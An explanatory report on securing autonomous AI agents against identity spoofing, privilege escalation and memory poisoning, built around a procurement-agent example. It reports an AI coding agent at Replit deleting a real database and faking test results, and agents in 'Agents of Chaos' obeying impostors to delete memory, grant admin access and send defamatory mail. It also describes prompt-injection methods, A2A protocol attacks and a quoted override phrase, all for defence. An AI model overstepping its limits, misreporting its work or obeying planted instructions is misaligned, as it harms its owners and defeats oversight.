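# Security by design for autonomous AI agents: identity spoofing, privilege escalation and memory poisoning

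## What is an autonomous agent, and what does security by design mean for one?

An autonomous AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools to reach a goal, with little human direction at each step. Agents can read email, search databases, change records and spend money, and many keep notes from one session to the next. Attackers can turn each of these abilities against the agent's owner. In identity spoofing, the attacker acts under the identity of another user, agent or service. Privilege escalation means gaining access to actions or data that the requester's permissions don't allow. Memory poisoning means putting false or malicious content into the agent's stored notes so that it affects later behaviour. Security by design means building limits into an agent's architecture before deployment, rather than adding filters once it is running.

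### The parts of an agent

The model at the centre of an agent is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. It cannot send an email or move money by itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the runtime, assembles its input, executes its tool calls and stores its memory. A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as "send this email" or "look up this contract". Tools connect the runtime to other systems, using credentials (passwords, keys or digital tokens) to gain access. They also bring back external data, such as web pages and incoming mail. Agent memory is information that the runtime saves in one session and puts back into the model's input in a later one.

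These parts work in a loop. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a system that takes in instructions, uses them to fetch more context, processes the results, perhaps acts, and returns a response. The agent can fetch context many times before it finishes.

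A manufacturer's procurement agent is one example of an autonomous agent, adapted from a scenario in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with partner agencies from four other countries in May 2026. Buyers, who order goods, and finance managers, who approve spending, give the agent instructions through a chat window. Suppliers have no account with the company, but the agent reads the emails they send to the purchasing inbox. It has tools to search that inbox, send email, read and change contracts, approve payments, and save or retrieve notes. Its memory holds each supplier's contact names, bank details and agreed terms, which the runtime adds to the input whenever that supplier comes up. Any session can write to this memory. The company's bookkeeping agent accepts the procurement agent's payment records without checking them.

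The agent does all of this through one service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. The company gave the account broad access so that missing permissions wouldn't hold up the agent's work, and reviewed that access only once, at launch. The account's permissions stay the same no matter who asks the agent to do something.

| Who | Read purchasing inbox | Change contracts | Approve payments |
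|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Yes | No | No |
| Finance manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier | No | No | No |
| Agent's service account | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a finance manager asks an agent to pay this month's steel invoice if it matches the contract. The runtime combines the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the manager's request and the stored notes on the steel supplier into one text. The model outputs a tool call to search the inbox. The runtime runs the search with the service account's credentials and appends the supplier's email to the text. Given this longer text, the model outputs a call to fetch the contract, and the runtime appends the contract too. The figures match, so the model outputs a call to approve payment to the bank account stored in memory. The payment system accepts the service account's token and pays. The model then writes a note for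 memory and an answer for the manager.

The model produced only text throughout, and the runtime turned that text into action. Ordinary software can therefore inspect a proposed payment and refuse it before the runtime carries it out.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The manager's request and the supplier's email reached the model in the same text. The runtime labels each piece as the user's words or a tool's output, but the labels are also part of that text, and nothing forces the model to follow them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes that measure which speaker a model internally attributes a passage to. They found that this attribution depends more on how the passage sounds than on its label. Web page text that sounds like a user's command is represented inside the model much as a real user's command would be. The degree of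 this confusion, measured before the model produces a word, predicts whether an attack will succeed.

Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in the model's input for the model to treat as an instruction. The steel supplier's email might contain white text on a white background stating that finance has already cleared the invoice and that the agent should pay it today to a new account. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) named this variant indirect prompt injection. The attacker leaves text where the agent is likely to retrieve it, without interacting with the agent directly. They demonstrated the attack against Bing's GPT-4 chat, among other systems.

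Mixing commands with data is an old flaw. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. A new signalling system fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and supply the user's text separately, so the database engine never interprets that text as a command.

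Language models have no equivalent yet. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that they may never have one, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from its input. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data more clearly, but the model still has no built-in distinction between the two.

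Developers have nonetheless cut the success rate of attacks considerably. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. No attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded across 129 test scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the preceding model, Opus 4.8.

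It is hard to judge how far such figures apply to a purchasing inbox, because results depend so much on the setting and the number of tries. For an older model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These tests differ from the ones for Opus 5, so the two sets of numbers do not form a trend. An attacker can send an inbox as many attempts as they like. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents.

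### Who may do what

Designers of shared computers faced a version of this problem half a century ago, when programs written by one person began to run on machines that held another person's files. Their vocabulary is still in use. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defined authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is a person, service or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. The procurement agent's token authenticates it to the payment system, but authorisation determines whether it may approve a $40,000 payment.

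The same paper set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user works with only the access the job requires. This limits the damage an accident or error can do and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. The procurement agent breaks this rule whenever a buyer asks it for a delivery date, because it looks up the answer with a login that could also approve a payment. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted every access to every object to be checked, and were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

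Three years before, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had described the component that should do the checking. His report for the US Air Force called it a reference monitor: it compares each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of authorised uses. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism:

- nobody can tamper with it;
- the system always invokes it;
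- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

He judged Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against these conditions. With 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was too large to meet the last one. A large language model falls much further short, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can check line by line, and text in its input can alter what it does. An instruction to the agent such as "never pay an unconfirmed account" may well reduce mistakes, but the model cannot serve as its own reference monitor, so ordinary software outside it has to do that job. Anderson added that a reference monitor depends on authentication, since a check on permissions is worth little if the system is wrong about who is asking.

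Organisations later drifted away from checking every access. They checked people at the edge of the corporate network and then let them reach a broad range of systems inside. Zero trust is a reaction against that habit. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, also from NIST, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) assume that an attacker is already present, so they don't trust a request just because it comes from inside the network. A policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point passes or blocks it. They compare the older approach to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and are then trusted throughout the boarding area. The checkpoint can impose no further rules on people who have passed it, so Rose and colleagues want the trusted area to be as small as possible and the checks to be close to whatever needs protecting.

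The manufacturer reviewed the agent once, and the agent now moves freely between the inbox, the contracts and the payment system. Under zero trust, an enforcement point in front of the payment system would require a new authorization decision for every payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this approach for agents in general, with a central policy decision point evaluating each request.

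### The confused deputy

A check on every payment can still give the wrong answer if it covers only the agent's identity. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure of this kind at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

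No single piece of code had malfunctioned. According to Hardy, the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use when it opened a file. In general, a confused deputy is a program that has legitimate access and is induced to use it by someone who lacks that access.

The procurement agent is in the same position. Suppose a buyer who is not allowed to approve payments tells it to pay the outstanding steel invoice, or the supplier puts the same instruction in an email. The agent's service account is allowed to approve payments, so the agent pays the invoice. The logs show a trusted agent doing something it has permission to do, which delays detection. In the joint guidance's scenario, the attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, but also relies on the agent's permissions.

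Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler can write debugging output only to that file. This works for a compiler because its programmers decide which authority goes with which operation. David C doubts that anyone can do the same inside a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". He concludes that designers should concentrate on limiting the harm a confused model can do.

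The three attacks would target different parts of the procurement agent. In identity spoofing, an outsider could pose as a finance manager or a known supplier through the inbox or chat window, or a thief could use the service account's token to act as the agent. In privilege escalation, a buyer or a supplier would use a tool call to obtain a payment or contract change that only a finance manager may authorise. In memory poisoning, a false bank account saved in the supplier notes in March could redirect a payment in June.

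### Limits before filters

Anderson complained that the designers of 1972's systems had planned for accidents but never for malice, and he saw little chance of securing those systems by retrofit. Teams of testers kept breaking into them. Repairing the flaws a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all, and even if a team had ever failed to get in, that would not have shown the system to be secure. Prompt injection scores have the same limitation. A result of zero across 129 scenarios is good evidence about those scenarios and similar attacks, but attackers can write different ones.

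A filter that scans incoming text for signs of an attack also depends on a list of what to exclude, and that list can never be complete because an attacker can always rephrase "ignore previous instructions". Saltzer and Schroeder argued for the opposite default, in which the system refuses everything except what someone has explicitly permitted. Mistakes are easier to catch this way, because somebody soon complains when the system blocks something legitimate, while a mistake in a list of exclusions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed.

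David C therefore puts most weight on deterministic safeguards, ordinary code that limits what the system can do regardless of what the model outputs. For the procurement agent, this could be a payment tool that limits the amount and accepts only bank accounts a finance manager has confirmed. The company could also split the agent in two and give no payment credentials to the part that reads supplier mail. Neither measure depends on the model recognising an attack. Filters are still useful as an additional layer, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend them, but only as a partial mitigation.

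Limits of this kind make an agent less useful. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the procurement agent from doing the job the company bought it for. The agent has to read a supplier's words to handle an invoice, and suppliers are not allowed to approve payments, so after the first email it could only prepare the payment and leave the approval to a finance manager. That may be the right amount of automation, since the joint guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and approving payments is not such a task.

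Least privilege also becomes harder to apply, because it assumes that someone knows what the job requires, and an agent works out its steps as it goes. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. If an agent only answers questions about delivery dates, the company can leave out the payment tool. But if the job includes paying suppliers, someone has to decide in advance which payments the agent may make, on whose authority and to which accounts, and write those rules in a form that ordinary software can check.

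## How do the main threat lists classify attacks on agents?

A threat list, or taxonomy, sets out the attacks that designers should plan for, usually with countermeasures for each. A security team can use the list to check whether its own agent is exposed, and shared names let companies compare and count incidents. The main lists for agents come from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its ranking of web application flaws, and from Microsoft, MITRE and NIST. They cover much the same dangers but divide them differently. Some have separate entries for identity spoofing, privilege escalation and memory poisoning, while NIST's 2025 index has no entry for any of them.

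Many software teams have drawn these distinctions since the late 1990s using STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist whose initials stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Memory poisoning would count as tampering. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the fuller of its two main agent lists, says STRIDE is based on traditional software flaws and needs extending to cover AI.

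### Where the lists come from

OWASP published the first version of that list on February 17, 2025, with fifteen threats. An update in December added insecure protocols between agents and compromised suppliers, which made seventeen. The reader works through six questions about the agent:

- Does it work out its own steps?
- Does it rely on stored memory?
- Does it act through tools?
- Does it depend on authentication?
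- Does it need people to take part?
- Does it work with other agents?

A yes to any of the questions leads to a group of threats. Memory poisoning (T1) is listed under the question about memory, privilege compromise (T3) under the one about tools, and identity spoofing (T9) under the one about authentication.

OWASP's definitions differ slightly from the everyday meanings of these names. T1 covers both short-term memory (the text of the current session) and notes saved for later sessions. T3 covers weak permission management, such as an agent inheriting a role it should not have. If an attacker tricks an agent into misusing a tool it is allowed to use, OWASP calls this tool misuse (T2).

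The shorter *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* followed on December 10, 2025. OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies with contributing, and a board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute reviewed the list. Identity and privilege share one entry in this list, ASI03. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking inherited access. Memory and context poisoning is ASI06. Insecure communication between agents is ASI07, which would apply if someone posing as the procurement agent sent a forged payment record to the manufacturer's bookkeeping agent.

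Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published its taxonomy of agent failure modes in April 2025. The team started from failures it had seen in its own testing, then consulted colleagues across the company and outside practitioners. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make worse. It classifies agent impersonation as new, and memory poisoning and incorrect permissions as older.

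MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems drawn from real incidents and red-team demonstrations. Its tactics are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as getting in or staying in, and its techniques are ways of achieving them. In October 2025 MITRE and the security company Zenity added fourteen techniques and sub-techniques for agents. One of them, AI agent context poisoning, has separate sub-entries for stored memory and for the current conversation. ATLAS lists privilege escalation as a tactic, which an attacker can achieve through several techniques.

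NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is broader and covers attacks on machine learning in general. It is based on a literature review and conversations with experts. It classifies an attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index is arranged mostly by the property the attack damages (availability, integrity or privacy), with further headings for misuse and the supply chain. The section on agent security takes up less than a page.

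NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, on November 9, which gives agents far more space than the 2025 edition does. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index for them. Comments are open until December 18, and the entries may change afterwards, so the table below uses the final 2025 edition.

The draft also uses "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", as new US federal documents have done since an executive order of September 29, 2026. NIST's *Super intelligence*, a topic page that dates from 2017, was last changed on September 30, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also uses the new term. The new name doesn't mean that the systems are smarter than people. The abstract of the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues refers to challenges in the life cycle of "AI systems", and the 2026 draft has the same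 sentence with "SI systems". It helps to try both terms when searching for recent US guidance on agents.

### The three attacks in each list

The table includes another OWASP list, from a project on scoring the severity of AI vulnerabilities. OWASP ranks the list's ten risks by severity, most severe first, based on expert judgment. The positions shown come from an earlier version.

| List | Identity spoofing | Privilege escalation | Memory poisoning |
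|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP threats, 2025 | T9, identity spoofing and impersonation | T3, privilege compromise; T2, tool misuse, if the agent stays within its own permissions | T1, memory poisoning |
| OWASP Top 10, December 2025 | ASI03, identity and privilege abuse; ASI07 for messages between agents | ASI03 | ASI06, memory and context poisoning |
| OWASP severity list | 5, agent identity impersonation | 2, agent access control violation | 6, agent memory and context manipulation |
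| Microsoft, April 2025 | Agent impersonation | Incorrect permissions | Memory poisoning |
| MITRE ATLAS, October 2025 | Impersonation; valid accounts, if the attacker has stolen a login | Privilege escalation (a tactic), for example through agent tool invocation | AI agent context poisoning: memory |
| NIST, 2025 | No entry | No entry; the nearest is compromising connected resources | No entry; the nearest is indirect prompt injection |

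Codes in the same row can differ in scope. ASI06 includes the poisoning of document stores that an agent searches for background material (retrieval-augmented generation). OWASP's threats list, which includes T1, leaves most of that subject to an older OWASP list for language models. A company counting ASI06 incidents would therefore get a different total from one counting T1 incidents, even if both were counting the same events.

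### One fraud under each list

Suppose that in March a thief emails the manufacturer's purchasing inbox, posing as the steel supplier. The email contains a hidden instruction to save a new bank account for the supplier, and the agent follows it. In June a finance manager asks the agent to pay the latest steel invoice, and the agent sends the money to the thief's account.

Under OWASP's threats list, this attack is memory poisoning (T1). It also fits one of the scenarios for T2, in which an agent recalls false information and misuses a tool because of it. T9 is a doubtful fit because, although the thief posed as the supplier, T9 covers defeating authentication, and anyone can write to the inbox without authenticating. T3 arguably applies too, since the company let every session write to memory, including one that was handling a stranger's email.

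OWASP lists its own example of invoice fraud elsewhere, as human manipulation (T15). An attacker uses indirect prompt injection to make a business assistant show the wrong bank details for a vendor, and an employee who trusts the assistant sends the money. The method and the loss are nearly the same as in the steel fraud, except that here a person makes the transfer.

The Top 10 classifies the saved account as ASI06 and the email that planted it as ASI01, agent goal hijack. Microsoft's taxonomy classifies the attack as memory poisoning delivered through prompt injection. An analyst using ATLAS would record a sequence of indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and a tool call that moves the money. NIST's 2025 index classifies the fraud as an indirect prompt injection that violates integrity, and does not record the three months between the email and the payment.

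The label affects what the manufacturer fixes. If it records an indirect prompt injection, it will probably check incoming email in its next review, whereas if it records memory poisoning, it will check who can write to the supplier notes. It needs to check both, and of these records, only the ATLAS sequence shows this clearly.

OWASP's own publications classify the same incidents differently. In 2025 an attacker put a prompt into the code repository of Amazon's Q coding assistant, telling the assistant to wipe the user's system. Amazon unknowingly published it in an update, but the prompt failed to run as intended. The December version of the threats list, which OWASP had just revised to bring it into line with the Top 10, classifies this as a supply chain attack. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario that launched the Top 10 in the same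 month, uses it as an example of tool misuse, even though the Top 10 has its own supply chain entry. The post also cites a case at the software company Replit, where a coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results to hide the failure. It classifies this as a rogue agent, while the threats list classifies it as another supply chain attack.

Other organisations have had the same trouble. The first version of Cisco's taxonomy had separate categories for prompt injection and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. Cisco explains in *Evolving With Agentic Risk* that it merged them because the distinction was hard to apply in practice, and it expects that five researchers would classify the hardest cases differently.

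### Entry point, component or harm

Some of this disagreement comes from careless sorting, but much of it arises because every list involves a choice about how to classify attacks. An attack can be classified by how it gets in, which part of the system it corrupts, or its result. In the steel fraud, these are the email, the supplier notes and the lost money. A list that puts each attack in only one category can use only one of them.

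OWASP's threats list groups attacks mostly by component. This helps designers, who can skip the memory threats if their agent has no memory and can see which part needs a control if it does. The weakness is that attacks move between components. Memory poisoning, for example, has its own entry but also appears as a scenario under tool misuse, because the damage happens when the agent uses a tool.

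NIST's index groups attacks mainly by the harm they cause, which is more useful to someone deciding how much a failure would matter. But one technique can cause many harms, so the 2025 index lists prompt injection under four headings and indirect prompt injection under three. A developer looking for a defence therefore reaches the same technique from several headings. The categories of harm are also so broad that a fraudulent payment of $40,000 and a wrong delivery date are both integrity violations.

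Sorting attacks by entry point would group together everything that arrives by email. This helps whoever runs the email filter, but it makes the defence rely too heavily on that filter, and an attacker blocked at the inbox can try a web page or a shared document. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners partly avoids the choice by using five broad risk categories.

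For security by design, the component is the best starting point, because limits must be built into a specific part of the system. This works only if the team then traces the attack's later steps, as ATLAS does. A team that stopped at the supplier notes might protect them well but never limit payments.

### Are identity and privilege one problem?

The Top 10 puts identity spoofing and privilege escalation together in ASI03. This is practical because an attacker who steals the procurement agent's token gets both its identity and its permissions, and because in most companies the same staff manage both with the same software. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a commentary on the list, treats ASI03 as the agent version of identity and access management, which security teams have struggled with for years. *Agent Security*, from the newsletter securedgenai, also puts T3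 and T9 in a single group in its summary of OWASP's original fifteen threats.

The merger hides failures in which everyone's identity is correct. At Tymshare, the compiler and the user who ran it were both genuine, so stronger authentication would not have prevented the failure. Nor would it stop a buyer with a valid login from getting the procurement agent to approve a payment. A company that reads ASI03 as advice to issue better credentials could follow that advice fully and still have this flaw.

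OWASP's threats list separates the entries, but the boundary between them is odd. In one of its identity spoofing scenarios, an attacker uses hidden text to make an agent send malicious emails on behalf of a legitimate user. The agent really does act for that user and has the access it uses, and the attacker steers it without stealing or forging any credential. This is a confused deputy problem, which OWASP describes elsewhere in the same document.

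The clearest way to distinguish identity failures from privilege failures is to ask what would have stopped the attack. It is an identity failure if correctly identifying the requester would have been enough, and a privilege failure if the system knew who was asking and acted anyway. Many real attacks involve both, so the company has to fix both. The severity list ranks them separately, with access control second and impersonation fifth, which allows for one being worse than the other.

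### Is memory poisoning a kind of data poisoning?

In machine learning, data poisoning traditionally means corrupting the examples a model learns from. Memory poisoning is similar in that the attacker plants something that may cause harm long after the attacker has gone. Vassilev and colleagues discuss data poisoning of generative models under supply chain attacks, alongside tampering with the model.

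However, the steel fraud changed only a note in a database. The model's learned numbers are the same in June as they were in March. This makes the repair much easier, because the manufacturer can delete the note, whereas a developer with a poisoned model may have to train it again. By this reasoning, the attack is closer to prompt injection, since the planted text works by appearing in the model's input.

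Prompt injection is not a perfect fit either. The March email contained an instruction, but the note it left behind may contain only a supplier's name and a false account number, so by June a filter has no command to detect. A team that treats memory poisoning as prompt injection will tend to look for suspicious instructions and may never check whether a stored fact is true or who supplied it.

OWASP takes a position between the two. It says memory poisoning goes beyond "static data poisoning" because it corrupts an agent's memory while the agent is in use, and it names prompt injection as one way to do this. Another way is to write to memory that several users share. This is a good reason to give memory its own entry, as most of the lists now do. A separate entry draws attention to the step where the note is saved, which neither of the older categories covers and where ordinary software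 could still refuse to save it. A later section explains how poisoned records get in and take effect.

### What stands behind the rankings

OWASP's top ten list for agents is based on expert judgement and examples. When OWASP announced the list, it described more than a year of research and review, but gave no incident counts, loss figures or scoring formula to explain the order of the entries. By contrast, OWASP chose eight of the ten categories in the 2021 edition of its web application list from test data that companies had contributed, and the other two from a survey of practitioners.

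The examples are uneven too. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present the Top 10 as a response to real incidents, and name an incident for six of the ten entries. For memory poisoning they cite an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini. For ASI03 they mention leaked credentials but no particular case, and for ASI07 they name no incident. ASI03's third-place ranking is therefore an informed opinion, although identity and privilege aren't minor problems, since stolen credentials have been a common way into companies for years.

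OWASP's two ordered lists give a rough idea of how much such opinions vary. Attacks on memory are sixth in both, but cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others, are third in the earlier version of the severity list and eighth in the Top 10.

Agreement between organisations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people work on several of the lists. Apostol Vassilev, the first author of NIST's taxonomy, sat on the review board for the Top 10 and contributed to the severity list. The board also included Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, a co-author of NIST's 2025 edition, and two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team. Microsoft's taxonomy cites OWASP's threats list. This overlap brings in people who know the subject and helps the vocabulary converge. But if all the lists include memory poisoning, that doesn't show that several teams identified it independently.

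A short, ordered list is still useful, even if the order is only roughly right, because few companies have the staff to work through seventeen threats, let alone the whole of ATLAS. Helen Oakley, a security executive whom OWASP quoted at the launch, said that "security teams are asking where to start with agentic AI". A top ten gives them a starting point that they can take to a manager or write into a supplier contract. It also draws attention to problems that a busy development team might otherwise leave until after release.

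The argument against ranking threats is that the order has little to do with any particular agent. Memory poisoning cannot affect an agent without memory, but it may be the worst danger for one that stores bank details. The ranking also compares stages of one attack as if they were alternatives, since goal hijack, in first place, is often how an attacker brings about the tool misuse in second place or the memory poisoning in sixth. People are also tempted to treat a short list as complete. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover "only slices" of the problem. Cisco was introducing its own framework, but the table above supports this criticism, at least for NIST's 2025 edition.

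Another reason for caution is that many of the contributors sell security products, and the security company HUMAN used its quotation in OWASP's press release to promote one. But vendors also see attacks that nobody else does, so excluding vendors would make the lists worse. Published incident data would let outsiders check whether the order of the lists reflects the attacks customers face or the products vendors sell.

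The lists are more reliable as a check for omissions than as a guide to priorities. OWASP advises companies to choose a threat analysis method that suits their circumstances. The manufacturer could use the threats list to find which attacks apply to its agent, trace each one from entry to loss as in ATLAS, and then rank them by how much it could lose. A false delivery date in the supplier notes might delay production for a day, but the company should deal with false bank accounts first because one could send every later payment to a thief.

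## How are agents impersonated, and how can one prove who it is?

An attacker can impersonate the agent or someone the agent obeys. Attackers usually do this by stealing a key, registering an agent or tool under a familiar name, tampering with messages between agents, or claiming in writing to be someone with authority. The main defences are keys that only one agent holds and tokens that record both the agent and the person it is working for.

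### Stolen and shared keys

Many agents identify themselves with an API key, a long string of characters that the runtime sends with each request. The receiving system accepts the key from anyone, so whoever copies it can act as the agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. The keys usually last a long time, are hard to replace, and carry no information about who is using them. A thief may not have to break into the agent to steal a credential, because those that services pass among themselves can turn up in a log file or a crash report. The thief can then reuse one to start a new transaction for a larger amount.

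A contractor who found the token for the procurement agent's service account in a log could approve a payment from his own laptop, and the payment system would record the agent as the approver.

Sharing one key among many customers makes a leak much worse, as shown by a flaw at ServiceNow, whose software large organisations use to run IT support and other internal services. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider who knew a user's email address could act as that user in a customer's ServiceNow system. The flaw became public on January 12, 2026, when it was entered in the official catalogue of software vulnerabilities as the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026).

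Costello traced the flaw to two mistakes in the connections ServiceNow had added to let outside AI agents send requests to a customer's own agents. First, each connection required a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer and never changed it. Second, after accepting the secret, the connection matched the outsider to a ServiceNow account by email address, without requiring a password or a second factor such as a code from a phone. ServiceNow then treated the outsider's messages as the account owner's.

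By themselves, these mistakes would have allowed little more than misleading messages to IT staff. The greater danger came from an example agent, installed by ServiceNow for every customer of its AI product, that could create records in any table of the database. In a demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and had this agent create a user account with administrator rights, which he then logged in to. The agent asked for approval before each step, and ServiceNow sent those requests to an address Costello couldn't read. He replied anyway, still posing as the administrator, and the agent continued.

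ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the agent within a week of Costello's report. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. AppOmni described it as the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found up to then, which calls for some caution because AppOmni sells a product for securing ServiceNow. However, ServiceNow's own advisory confirmed that outsiders could impersonate users. Costello argues that requiring a second factor at the matching step would have stopped the attack. That makes it an identity failure, although the consequences would have been far less serious if the agent had had fewer powers.

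### Familiar names

Agents increasingly find tools and other agents through shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now runs, lets agents from different companies hand each other tasks. An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file at a standard web address that lists its name, publisher, skills and login method.

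In the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an agent's publisher writes the card that describes it, including its name and skills. An attacker could publish a card for a "steel billing agent", using a supplier's name and a plausible list of skills, and wait for a customer's procurement agent to send it contracts. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined what such an attacker could do while following every rule of the protocol. They used language models to turn the A2A specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it and found eleven attacks that would still work with every optional protection switched on. In one of them, an agent advertises a skill it doesn't have, receives a task containing confidential data, copies the data and returns invented results. The protocol raises no error because the agent has followed its rules.

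In MCP, the software that connects to tools can also be impersonated. An application can identify itself by pointing to a description at a web address it controls, but a malicious program on the user's own computer can point to a well-known application's description and collect the login. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that these descriptions cannot prevent this by themselves, and requires the login page to show clearly where it will send the user's authorisation.

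### Messages between agents

An attacker can interfere with the messages two agents exchange. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) distinguishes three attacks on the tokens that carry a user's authority: altering a token in transit, making up a false user or agent identity, and using a genuine token for a different delegation. In the manufacturer's case, a thief using the third attack might copy a finance manager's real authorisation for one invoice and attach it to a request from another agent.

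Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A allows attacks of this kind. The protocol groups related tasks into a context, so that an agent can remember earlier requests and approvals. Each task belongs to the client that created it, but the context has no owner. Suppose the steel supplier's agent and a rival's agent both deal with the procurement agent through A2A. If the rival learned the supplier's context identifier, it could add a task there and get an answer that draws on the supplier's prices. Its messages would also stay in the history and could distort later answers to the supplier.

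A longer chain of agents creates another weakness, because in A2A each agent can identify only its direct caller. If a user gives a task to agent A, which passes it through agent B to agent C, and agent C needs a login for an outside service, its request for credentials travels back up the chain. The user sees a request that seems to come from agent A and supplies the credentials. An attacker who controls agent B can copy them on their way to agent C and reuse them.

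Experts who reviewed the method's output by hand upheld 73.3% of the vulnerabilities it flagged. When Lotfi and colleagues rebuilt the attacks described here in separate verification tools, each one worked despite A2A's existing protections and failed once they added a proposed fix. They analysed the specification, not live systems, and a careful developer can add an ownership check that the specification omits. But a company that deals with many outside agents cannot count on all their developers to do so. Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and credential problems to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes.

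### Claims in plain text

The simplest way to impersonate someone is to write "I am the finance manager" and hope the agent accepts the claim. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this and many other attacks in *Agents of Chaos*. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse six agents that had email accounts, stored memory, command-line access and accounts on Discord, a chat service.

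A researcher impersonated Chris, the owner of an agent called Ash, by changing their Discord display name to "Chris". In the channel where the researcher had already made suspicious requests, Ash checked the account's permanent user ID, found that it didn't match Chris's, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the name and tone as proof of identity. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted its memory and settings files, changed its own name and gave the researcher administrative access. In a later test, another impostor posing as Chris got Ash to send a defamatory message about a named person to its whole mailing list.

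This case involved one agent in a deliberately permissive setup, running a model from early 2026, so we can infer little from it about how often such tricks work. But other models could fail in the same way, because Discord supplied the correct user ID in both channels and the system relied on the model to check it. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's ID to the agent's standing instructions, which should help. Having the runtime compare the IDs in ordinary code before the model receives the message would be safer still.

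Asking for confirmation doesn't help if the impostor can answer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points to two more incidents in the same study. Two agents rightly distrusted an email supposedly from their owner, but checked with a Discord account that the attacker might also have controlled. Another agent asked twice before a destructive reset, and both times the person who had requested it confirmed. Costello's blind reply to the ServiceNow agent worked for the same reason.

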